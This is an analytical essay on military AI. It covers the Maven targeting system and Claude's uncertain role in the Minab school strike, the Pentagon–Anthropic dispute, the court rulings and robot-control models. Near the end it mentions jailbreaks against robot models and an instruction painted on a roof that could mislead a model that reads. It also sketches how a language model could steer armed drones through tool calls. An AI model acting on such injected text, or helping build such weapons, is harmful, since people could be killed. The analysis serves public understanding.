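The Maven Smart System grew out of the 2017 drone-video project, but computer vision is now only one part of it. Albergotti describes a single program, built by Palantir on top of its older Gotham software, in which officers plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping. It combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data. Vision models can mark objects in the images or compare an old picture of a site with a new one. The program can also suggest targets, help officers rank them, and work out how much fuel and which munitions an attack would need. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and to help choose weapons.

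Claude was added to this software late. In November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use the model through Palantir's products. According to Albergotti, Maven uses Claude to scan and summarise relevant documents quickly. US officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. That seems to conflict with the *Washington Post* report that Maven, running with Claude, had produced hundreds of targets in Iran.

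These two accounts may differ less than they seem to. A "point of interest" on a list becomes a target once an officer approves it, so officials could truthfully deny that Claude creates targets whether most of the list had passed through it or it had only shortened reports. The denial therefore doesn't show how much an officer's decision depends on the model's output.

People check targets at several points. Armed forces call a military complex in a known place a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance. Albergotti's sources think the compound next to the school was probably on a list that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has built up over decades. Military lawyers examine that list, and reviewers look at such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If something seems odd, the reviewers can ask for a vision model to compare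 satellite images in detail.

That account describes normal practice, and much of it rests on what former officials expect to have happened. Public reports on the Minab strike don't establish whether anyone asked for the image comparison, how long the last reviewers spent on the site, or whether Claude summarised anything about it. According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said only that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that people approved the strike, a statement compatible with every explanation that follows.

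### People, a database or too much trust

The school building stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that Livingstone cites. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval installation. By 2026 it had been open for several years and had its own website.

Albergotti's sources blame the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Analysts missed the new walls and the separate entrance, and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. This was a serious failure, since even Iranian business listings included the school. A week earlier, the Washington Post (2026) had spoken to more than a dozen people and similarly concluded that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

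Albergotti goes further and says that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, but his argument treats several different systems as one. He mentions hallucination and sycophancy, which are failings of language models, and then says that "AI" can take in more information than people can, by examining satellite images more closely or searching the internet. Comparing images is a job for a vision model, while a language model could search for a school's website if it had internet access and was told to look. Either might have caught the error. But Maven already had access to both kinds of model, and the school stayed on the target list.

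He also compares the debate to the one over self-driving cars, which can be safer than human drivers on balance even though single accidents turn the public against them. The comparison works only if someone can count the accidents. A car company usually learns of a crash at once and can calculate its crash rate per mile. After an air strike, the attacker may never find out who was in the building, and in this case the attacker had published nothing eight months later. Albergotti's warning that automation could repeat a deadly error on a large scale fits targeting better.

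Baker's account centres on a defence database that still listed the building as military, so the officers who planned the strike were working from a false description. Longreads (2026) quotes the passage in which he draws on Lucy Suchman, whose 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* examines how formal procedures hide the work behind their results. "Plans always look complete afterward," Baker writes. The school's file described a military facility and had no visible gaps, so an officer who opened it would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

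His broader criticism is of the long effort to shorten the "kill chain", the steps between detecting something and destroying it. In his view, people decided over many years to remove human decisions from those steps, and talk about a rogue chatbot hides their part in it. This is a better explanation than the one about Claude because it accounts for the outdated label, which reporters have found. It also doesn't depend on which company's model was in the software.

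The summary printed above Baker's essay is less careful, stating flatly that language models had nothing to do with the targeting. In March, nobody outside the military could have known that. The error fairly clearly began without Claude, because the building changed use long before Palantir added Claude to its products. But Claude could still have passed the error on. If an officer asked it to summarise the records on the compound, a summary faithful to those records would have repeated that the compound was military, and its fluency might have made the claim seem better founded than it was. Tests for hallucination wouldn't detect this problem, because the model wouldn't have invented anything.

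Later reporting attributed a larger role to software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays an investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then recommended it as one of the targets for the first day of the war. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Target lists took minutes to work through instead of the hours they had taken in earlier conflicts, and specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff to cuts, did not assess the site.

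Bloomberg's account agrees with Baker's about the label but contradicts the idea that AI played no part. It doesn't implicate Claude, because Maven could produce a recommendation by applying a simple ranking rule to a list of military sites. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If so, the correct information was on record but didn't reach the people who chose the targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both the old database, MIDB, and its replacement, MARS, and the move to MARS has run late.

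### The investigations

On 11 March *The New York Times* reported on a leaked preliminary Pentagon inquiry, which had found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated targeting data. Officials told the newspaper that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was more likely an ordinary human mistake. Their view of the technology deserves less weight than their admission about the data, because they were speaking less than two weeks after the strike about software that their department had chosen and was still using.

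The inquiry then stalled. According to KEYT, the Pentagon gave it to a general from outside Central Command, and lawmakers said in July that the general had submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command had held it since. In May, Cooper told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end" and conceded that the strike "correlated" with an American missile.

Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quotes a complaint from the same day that 80 days had passed without the United States taking responsibility. RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 20 October that the inquiry was continuing and that the results would come out when the time was right. A few days earlier, Bloomberg's sources had said that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

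In September, the UN mission reported that it had found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes and had reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. According to Reuters, the mission considered the failure to update the intelligence worse than negligence, because US forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. Whoever relies on a record that may be ten years old is responsible for checking it, whatever software displays it.

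The mission also described the intelligence somewhat differently, saying that the United States had relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. An old label alone would not explain that information. Both accounts could be true, for instance if planners received a report of a commander in the compound and looked up its buildings in a database that still included the school. But if the report was the main reason for the attack, even a perfect database might not have prevented it, and investigators would need to find out who supplied the report and who believed it.

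Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September were concerned about more than weapons that select and engage targets. They warned that a person's approval may not be enough to keep humans in control, because AI now helps to identify and recommend targets and leaves less time to intervene. This is the right lesson to draw from Minab, where by every account a person approved the strike and the approval failed to protect the children.

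### How the diagnosis changes the remedy

Each explanation calls for a different repair, and a repair for one fault can leave the others exactly as they were.

| Suspected fault | Evidence in this case | Remedy | What the remedy would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model invented or garbled a fact | None made public | Test its summaries against the original documents and link each claim to its source | A false record that the model repeats accurately |
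| A vision model missed signs of a school | Unclear whether anyone used one on the site | Compare new and old images of every fixed target | A building that changes its use but not its appearance |
| A database kept an old label | Several reports agree | Give each entry an expiry date and make sure that corrections reach the target list | A change since the last check |
| Planners worked too fast | Reports of rushed lists and absent specialists | Limit the number of targets per reviewer and require a civilian-harm check | An error that nothing in the file reveals |

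Banning Claude from Maven would address only the first fault, for which there is no public evidence here. The old label would still be in the database, and another program or a tired analyst could put the school on the list. Better object detectors would do just as little, since finding every truck in a picture doesn't establish whether the building behind it is a barracks or a school. Giving labels an expiry date looks more promising. The wall was there by 2016, so a rule that analysts must re-examine every site at least every five years would have required them to check the building again before the war.

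The effect of pace is easy to underestimate. Suppose that 20 reviewers each have 16 working hours before an attack and must check 1,000 sites. They can spend about 19 minutes on each:

20 × 16 × 60 / 1,000 ≈ 19.

If software lengthens the list to 5,000 sites, the time for each falls to less than 4 minutes, which may be enough to read a file but not to compare ten years of satellite images. These numbers are invented, but Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a *Washington Post* report that planners added hundreds of locations to the real list in the weeks before the war. It is unclear whether the school was among them. If it had been on the list for years, haste in February explains only why the last check failed, since earlier analysts had plenty of time to notice the wall.

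Central Command has mostly responded with more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian. The military has added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets.

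Such checks could save many lives, even if most of their warnings are wrong. Imagine a list of 2,000 sites, 10 of which are really civilian. A check that catches 90 per cent of the civilian sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others produces 9 true warnings and about 100 false ones, so its precision is only about 8 per cent:

9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 0.08.

Frequent false alarms would be disastrous in a drone's detector. In a system that checks for schools, a false alarm takes up perhaps an hour of an analyst's time, while missing a school can kill everyone inside, so the military should accept many false alarms. It also needs enough analysts to review them, or the analysts will start dismissing warnings unread.

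The changes have two weaknesses. Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a false label may stay there after the software has flagged it and mislead the next person who looks up the site. And if officers trusted Maven's recommendations too much before the strike, they may now assume that somebody has cleared any target without a warning. The tenth civilian site in the example would then be in more danger than before.

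### Whether it was reasonable to ask about Claude

There were good reasons to ask about Claude. The model was part of the system, officials confirmed that it helped to identify points of interest, and the Pentagon released almost nothing that would have ruled it out as a cause. A model that summarises documents can omit a crucial line, so if there was a note about the school, it is fair to ask whether a summary dropped it. Plane crash investigators likewise examine the autopilot even when they suspect the pilot.

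Asking whether a chatbot chose the target became less reasonable when it drew attention away from other questions. By mid-March, several newspapers had reported that the data were out of date, and it was then more useful to ask who maintained the record and who had checked it. The word "chose" was also somewhat misleading. In a letter to *The Guardian*, *Don't blame AI for the Iran school bombing*, Mellor (2026) objects to language that treats language models as moral agents. She writes that if a company sold fast cars before fitting proper brakes, we would blame the people who ran the company and would not say that the cars had "connived" to kill anyone.

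But her point is about blame, and what the model did is still an open question. An officer can be fully responsible for a strike that a misleading summary made more likely. Maven's records could probably settle the question if the Pentagon kept them, since they would show which documents Claude received about the compound, what it wrote, and whether anyone read it before approving the target.

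## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons

On 27 February 2026, the day before the strike on Minab, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The order gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude, so the model was still part of its targeting software on the morning of the strike. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The first limit applied the term "fully autonomous weapons", devised for missiles and drones, to a language model in a data centre.

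### From a usage policy to an ultimatum

Both limits predated the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that US agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy listing prohibited uses. By January 2026, the policy for military customers was looser than the public one and allowed offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and a contract in July 2025, without treating these limits as a security problem.

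In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required the wording "any lawful use" in all the department's contracts for AI services. The Next Web (2026) quotes emails from the court record in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that US law permits domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule it out.

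Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without limits. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military contracts. Or he might compel it to comply using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied Claude was essential to it.

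The Pentagon had said publicly that it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the dispute might therefore depend on what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the department's last offer included "legalese" that would let it disregard the safeguards at will. The dispute was more about who would have the final say over any future weapon than about one already planned.

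Trump announced the ban at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then accused Anthropic in a post of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

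### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. According to the extracts it published, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep security-cleared staff involved. A few days later it added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

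In a memo to Anthropic's staff that leaked in early March, Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater". That is too dismissive of the cloud restriction, which makes some weapons much harder to build, but it is a reasonable objection to the clause on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target. If senior officials had approved a weapon under the directive, OpenAI's clause would apparently not stop the department from using a model to direct it, whereas Anthropic's limit would.

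### A weapon term for a model in a data centre

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical too.

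The second half of his definition closely follows the directive, but the first half is narrower. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it. His word "entirely" suggests that Anthropic's limit might not cover such a weapon. But the usage policy's phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" could be broader, since warfare includes planning and command as well as weapons.

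Claude is poorly suited to steering a drone. It runs on many linked chips, so the drone would have to send it pictures over a radio link and wait for an answer. Suppose the drone flies at 30 metres a second and the answer takes two seconds. The drone covers 60 metres in that time:

30 × 2 = 60.

With a small onboard detector that needs 39 milliseconds per image, it covers about 1.2 metres:

30 × 0.039 ≈ 1.2.

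A delay of two seconds matters much less when the task is to decide which of 40 trucks to attack. In a plausible autonomous weapon that includes Claude, the model would therefore choose targets and send their coordinates through tool calls, and drones would use onboard detectors to find and hit them. Keeping the model in the cloud, as OpenAI does, makes such a weapon slower and easier to jam but does not rule it out. Whether the directive counts the weapon as autonomous also doesn't depend on where the model runs.

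The limit therefore governs how people connect the model to other systems. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic couldn't build it into Claude. According to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach*, the company's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said this was not currently possible because the model would need to detect whether a human was involved. Claude can write the same coordinates for an officer to read or for a launcher to act on. Anthropic also can't see the department's prompts or enforce the limit technically, so it has to rely on the department to keep its promise.

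### Three uses

Suppose first that Claude translates and summarises 400 intercepted calls between Iranian officers. The limit on weapons permits this, and Amodei said the Pentagon already used Claude for intelligence analysis. If the calls came from mass collection of Americans' conversations, the limit on surveillance would bar the same work. Neither limit depends on how accurate the translation is.

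The limit also permits Claude to rank targets for an officer's approval. Amodei's definition doesn't specify how long the officer must spend checking the targets or what evidence the officer must see. A person approved the Minab strike, so it would not have violated Anthropic's limit even if Claude had recommended the building. Approving 50 targets with one click would probably satisfy the limit too, because a person has still formally made the decision. The limit would bar the software from later adding a fifty-first target and attacking it without a person's approval.

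Using Claude to direct drones may or may not violate the limit. If officers choose the trucks and Claude only divides them among the drones and plans the routes, people have selected the targets. If Claude picks trucks out of incoming reports and sends armed drones to destroy them without approval, it violates the limit. A system in which Claude picks the trucks and an officer has ten seconds to cancel each attack falls between these cases. The directive would call that system autonomous, but it is unclear whether Amodei's wording covers it.

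Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* quotes an Anthropic spokesman who said that every version of the company's proposed terms would have allowed "missile defense and similar uses". This was an exception to the limit, since an interceptor that fires by itself selects and engages targets. The exception is sensible because an incoming missile has nobody on board and may leave only seconds to react. But Michael rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, and he had a point. The Navy's Phalanx gun, for instance, can shoot at crewed aircraft as well as missiles, and the two sides would have had to agree on whether that was a "similar use".

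| Use of the model | Anthropic's limit on weapons | OpenAI's clause on weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting foreign intelligence | Permits | Permits |
| Ranking targets for an officer's approval | Permits, however brief the check | Permits |
| Planning drone routes to targets that officers chose | Permits | Permits |
| Choosing targets and sending armed drones, with an officer able to cancel | Unclear | Bars only if law or policy requires more human control |
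| Choosing targets and sending armed drones with no officer involved | Bars | Bars only if law or policy requires human control |
| Automated missile defence | Permits, as an exception | Bars only if law or policy requires human control |

### Reliability and the right to decide

Amodei's main reason for the limit was that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He added that such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops do, and that proper guardrails did not yet exist. Anthropic said in its complaint, quoted by Common Dreams, that it had never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. The claim of unreliability therefore rests on missing evidence rather than a measured error rate, and nobody knows how far Claude falls short. The missing evidence is reason enough for a manufacturer to refuse, since whoever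 wants to put a system in a weapon should have to show that it works. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to do joint research on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The Pentagon replies that elected leaders, working within the law, should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change a statute, but neither can replace a software company's management. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Anthropic calls one version of this story, in which officials would need permission to intercept missiles, "patently false". If a contract did require such calls, a commander would be right to reject it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank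 close to Trump, argues more broadly that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of critical software.

This is a good argument for buying from someone else. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and that the company has never challenged this. The argument is a weaker reason to think that "any lawful use" would restrain anybody. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons in general, and the main American rule about them is a directive that the defense secretary can rewrite, so the department would be setting its own limit. Some members of Congress want to set rules themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A statute would make "lawful" more specific without letting a company decide what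 it means.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defense secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from a 2018 act on supply chain security, and challenges to its use go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

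In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing, and misused a statute about sabotage by adversaries.

Part of the government's case was technically mistaken. In a four-page memo that gave the government's whole rationale, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data. But a deployed model's parameters do not change by themselves. Anthropic has no access to the copies on the department's systems, and to change one it has to train a replacement, which the department tests before use. By the time the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled, the government had conceded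 that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court described the remaining issue as one of "trust".

The Washington court, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the second designation while the case was pending, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform functions the department considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude and to bar its use in defence work.

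Katsas's fear is about future versions of the model, which makes it more plausible than the story about a remote switch. Testers can find a hidden restriction only by trying a prompt that triggers it, and they might miss it. But this is true of every company's language model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That is a reason to test all such models carefully, not just Anthropic's. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice or sabotage, and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

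The same unpredictability supports Anthropic's position. Katsas himself asked the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, what was wrong with restricting lethal autonomous use if the model was not reliable enough to choose "which bombs to drop". Swingle answered that the company was demanding an "operational veto" that it could use according to its own view of what was lawful.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Neither court has been asked to define a fully autonomous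 weapon, so even a final judgment may leave the term undefined.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

While the courts were considering the designation, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

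The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarizes the demand as no "kill switches" and connects it to the Anthropic dispute. Klare likewise sees an attempt to stop other companies from imposing their own limits. The wording does not fully fit that purpose, because it forbids companies to have the "capability" to prevent use, and Anthropic had only a contract term that it could not enforce technically. Officials may decide that a contract term counts, but that would stretch the text.

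The memorandum's wording fits some drone suppliers better than it fits Anthropic. It uses the broad statutory definition of AI, which covers object detectors as well as chatbots. A manufacturer that can switch off a drone's guidance software through a remote update has exactly the power the memorandum prohibits. The rule grew out of a dispute about a language model, but it could require bigger changes from companies that make targeting software.

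The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, which it defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". Taken literally, this requirement would keep Claude out of autonomous weapons until someone had tested it for that use. That is close to what Anthropic wanted, and the remaining disagreement is about who judges the tests.

Another clause gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a note for the law firm's clients, warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Any contract that relies on "department policy" therefore needs to specify a date. OpenAI has said its agreement refers to the rules in force when it signed, so the department would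 have to follow the 2023 directive when using OpenAI's models, even after a new version replaces it. Anthropic's limit does not refer to the directive, so a new version would not loosen it.

### What the limit leaves out

Many critics of the Pentagon also think Anthropic set its limits in the wrong place. Batt, in *The Problem with AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*, argues that the company's "meager guardrails" would not contain the human cost of military AI even if the Pentagon accepted them. Tech Justice Law's *Human Rights and Tech Organizations Amicus Brief Anthropic v. DOW* (2026) argued to the California court that military AI poses catastrophic risks "even without full autonomy", and accused the Pentagon of using Anthropic's technology in violations of international law. Before the war with Iran began, Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*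 (2026) raised questions about decision support, citing Claude's alleged use in the raid that captured Venezuela's president.

The three uses show that these critics are right about the limit's scope, since it doesn't cover the first two. The limit still has some value, because an officer who spends four minutes on a target will catch some errors that a fully automatic system would act on. But to prevent rushed approvals, a company would need different terms, such as a minimum time for each review or a link from every claim in a summary to the original document. The Pentagon would probably resist those terms more strongly, because they would slow down work it already uses Claude for.

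Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), published four days after the ban, raised the older objections that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants and can't interpret the subtle clues that reveal people's intentions. In a weapon that combined Claude with drones, the drones' detectors would make many of these judgments. Human Rights Watch's objections would therefore stand even if tests proved Claude reliable at choosing targets from reports, and improving the detectors would not resolve Amodei's doubts about Claude.

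Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, the source of the 50 per cent accuracy figure, has argued most forcefully that the dispute over company limits has distracted people from how unreliable generative AI is in the uses that both sides accept. Amodei's statement gives her some support, since it describes frontier models as too unreliable for one military use but recommends them for "mission-critical" intelligence analysis and operational planning, without giving error rates for either. The two judgements are compatible if people catch most of the model's mistakes in analysis and planning. Anthropic can't check whether they do because it can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so the Pentagon would have to provide the evidence.

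Michael, on the other side of the dispute, complained about the same imbalance. He told Pirate Wires that the two sides had discussed many things, but that the leaks to the press were all about surveillance and an "autonomous weapons Skynet scary world". He suspected Anthropic of choosing the most frightening topics to win over customers and recruits. But its limits on those two uses were the only restrictions the company had refused to drop, so reporters had good reason to write about them, whatever its motives.

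## Systems that combine both kinds, and the case for one term

Developers are merging target-recognition systems with general-purpose models, which is the best reason to doubt the distinction between them. If one network can process video, follow a spoken order and steer a machine, it seems pointless to separate evidence about detectors from evidence about chatbots. Developers can join the two kinds loosely, by letting a language model call a detector as a tool, or tightly, by training one network to do both jobs. They can also use a general model to build a narrow one and leave the general model out of the finished weapon.

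### How one network turns pictures and orders into movement

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and returns text. Software first cuts the picture into squares. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels might become 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. An image network turns each square into a list of numbers that reflects its content and its surroundings. A small connecting layer then converts these lists into tokens, the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the 256 picture tokens and a question, such as "How many trucks are on the bridge?", and generates an answer one token at a time. Developers train the vision-language model on huge numbers of pictures with captions, and then on questions and answers about pictures.

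Such a model isn't limited to a list of classes, so it can describe a tank's crew surrendering. It can also describe things that aren't there, such as an aircraft on an empty runway if most of the runways in its training pictures had aircraft on them. It doesn't give each object a confidence score that an operator could set a threshold on, unless developers add one.

A vision-language-action model adds movement. Google's RT-2, an early example from 2023, controlled a robot arm by treating movements as words. Its developers divided the range of each movement into 256 steps, and the model predicted the number of a step just as it would predict the next word. Suppose that the robot's hand can move up to 10 centimetres left or right at a time. Each step is then about 0.8 millimetres, and step 160 means a move of 2.5 centimetres to the right:

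−10 + 160 × 20/256 = 2.5.

Eight numbers specified the hand's position, its rotation, the gripper and a signal to stop. The arm moved, the camera took a new picture, and the model started again. Some newer models use an extra network that produces about a second of smooth motion at a time.

The examples of movement usually come from people who steer a robot by remote control while software records the pictures, the instruction and the motions. These recordings are scarce, much like labelled pictures of tanks. Google DeepMind (2025) eased the shortage with Gemini Robotics 1.5, which can apply what it has learned on one robot to another. A humanoid robot could also perform tasks that the developers had shown only to a different robot, ALOHA 2.

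The same design could in principle fly a drone. The model would receive video and an order such as "attack the truck behind the barn", and output changes in speed and direction. Its task would make it perception-and-targeting AI, although its design would be related to a chatbot's.

### Results from factories and simulations

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) adds that the company wants the model to learn faster and work safely in disorderly surroundings. The best-known result comes from a more orderly setting, working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed them.

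Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the whole task, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Together they succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, which greatly affects how precisely the success rate can be known. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to almost 100 per cent. With 2,400 successes in 2,500 attempts, the range would be about 95 to 97 per cent. The trial also did not test whether the robot could find brackets that someone had tried to hide. It is good evidence that a combined system can do repetitive work in a known place, but weak evidence that one could find a camouflaged vehicle.

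General language models can control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models that wrote and ran programs to move a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Over ten tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

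The models' abilities varied widely by task, which the totals don't show. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. On the other seven tasks, it succeeded in 31 of 70 scenes, or 44 per cent. All the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

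Test results are mixed on whether general models have overtaken specialised ones. 华尔街见闻's October article *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, in which four general models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and judging space. All four trailed a specialised model at complex handling, such as opening doors and pouring. Noisy pictures and a partly covered lens lowered all four scores, but GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost four times as many points as Claude Opus 5.5, so it would be too broad to conclude that general models cope badly with poor video.

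In late November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked language models first and second on an index of robot control, ahead of every model designed for it. Both findings may be right, because the tests differ and OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models in between. Playground also reports that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

These results show that language models can see and act. Some findings about chatbots therefore now apply to machines that move, including their vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are disguised requests that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Google DeepMind has published several hundred such requests for testing robots. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of them, and the older Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82 per cent. Jailbreaks don't work on a standard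 detector, because it doesn't take text. An enemy has to disguise a roof to fool a detector, but painting an instruction on the roof might be enough to fool a model that can read.

### Targeting agents and drone swarms

The Department of War (2026) ordered seven "pace-setting projects" in a strategy memo of 9 January. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon's AI office, called the CDAO until November, promised "initial targeting agents within the first year" in a timeline. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department's launch announcement in June, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. It adds that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

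A targeting agent, on this description, is a loosely joined decision support system. A language model might read reports, call a detector or a map database as a tool, and write up the options. "Kill chain execution" sounds like a larger role, although it could mean passing an approved order to the right unit. Officials' statements about Claude's part in Maven also left the line between suggesting targets and selecting them unclear.

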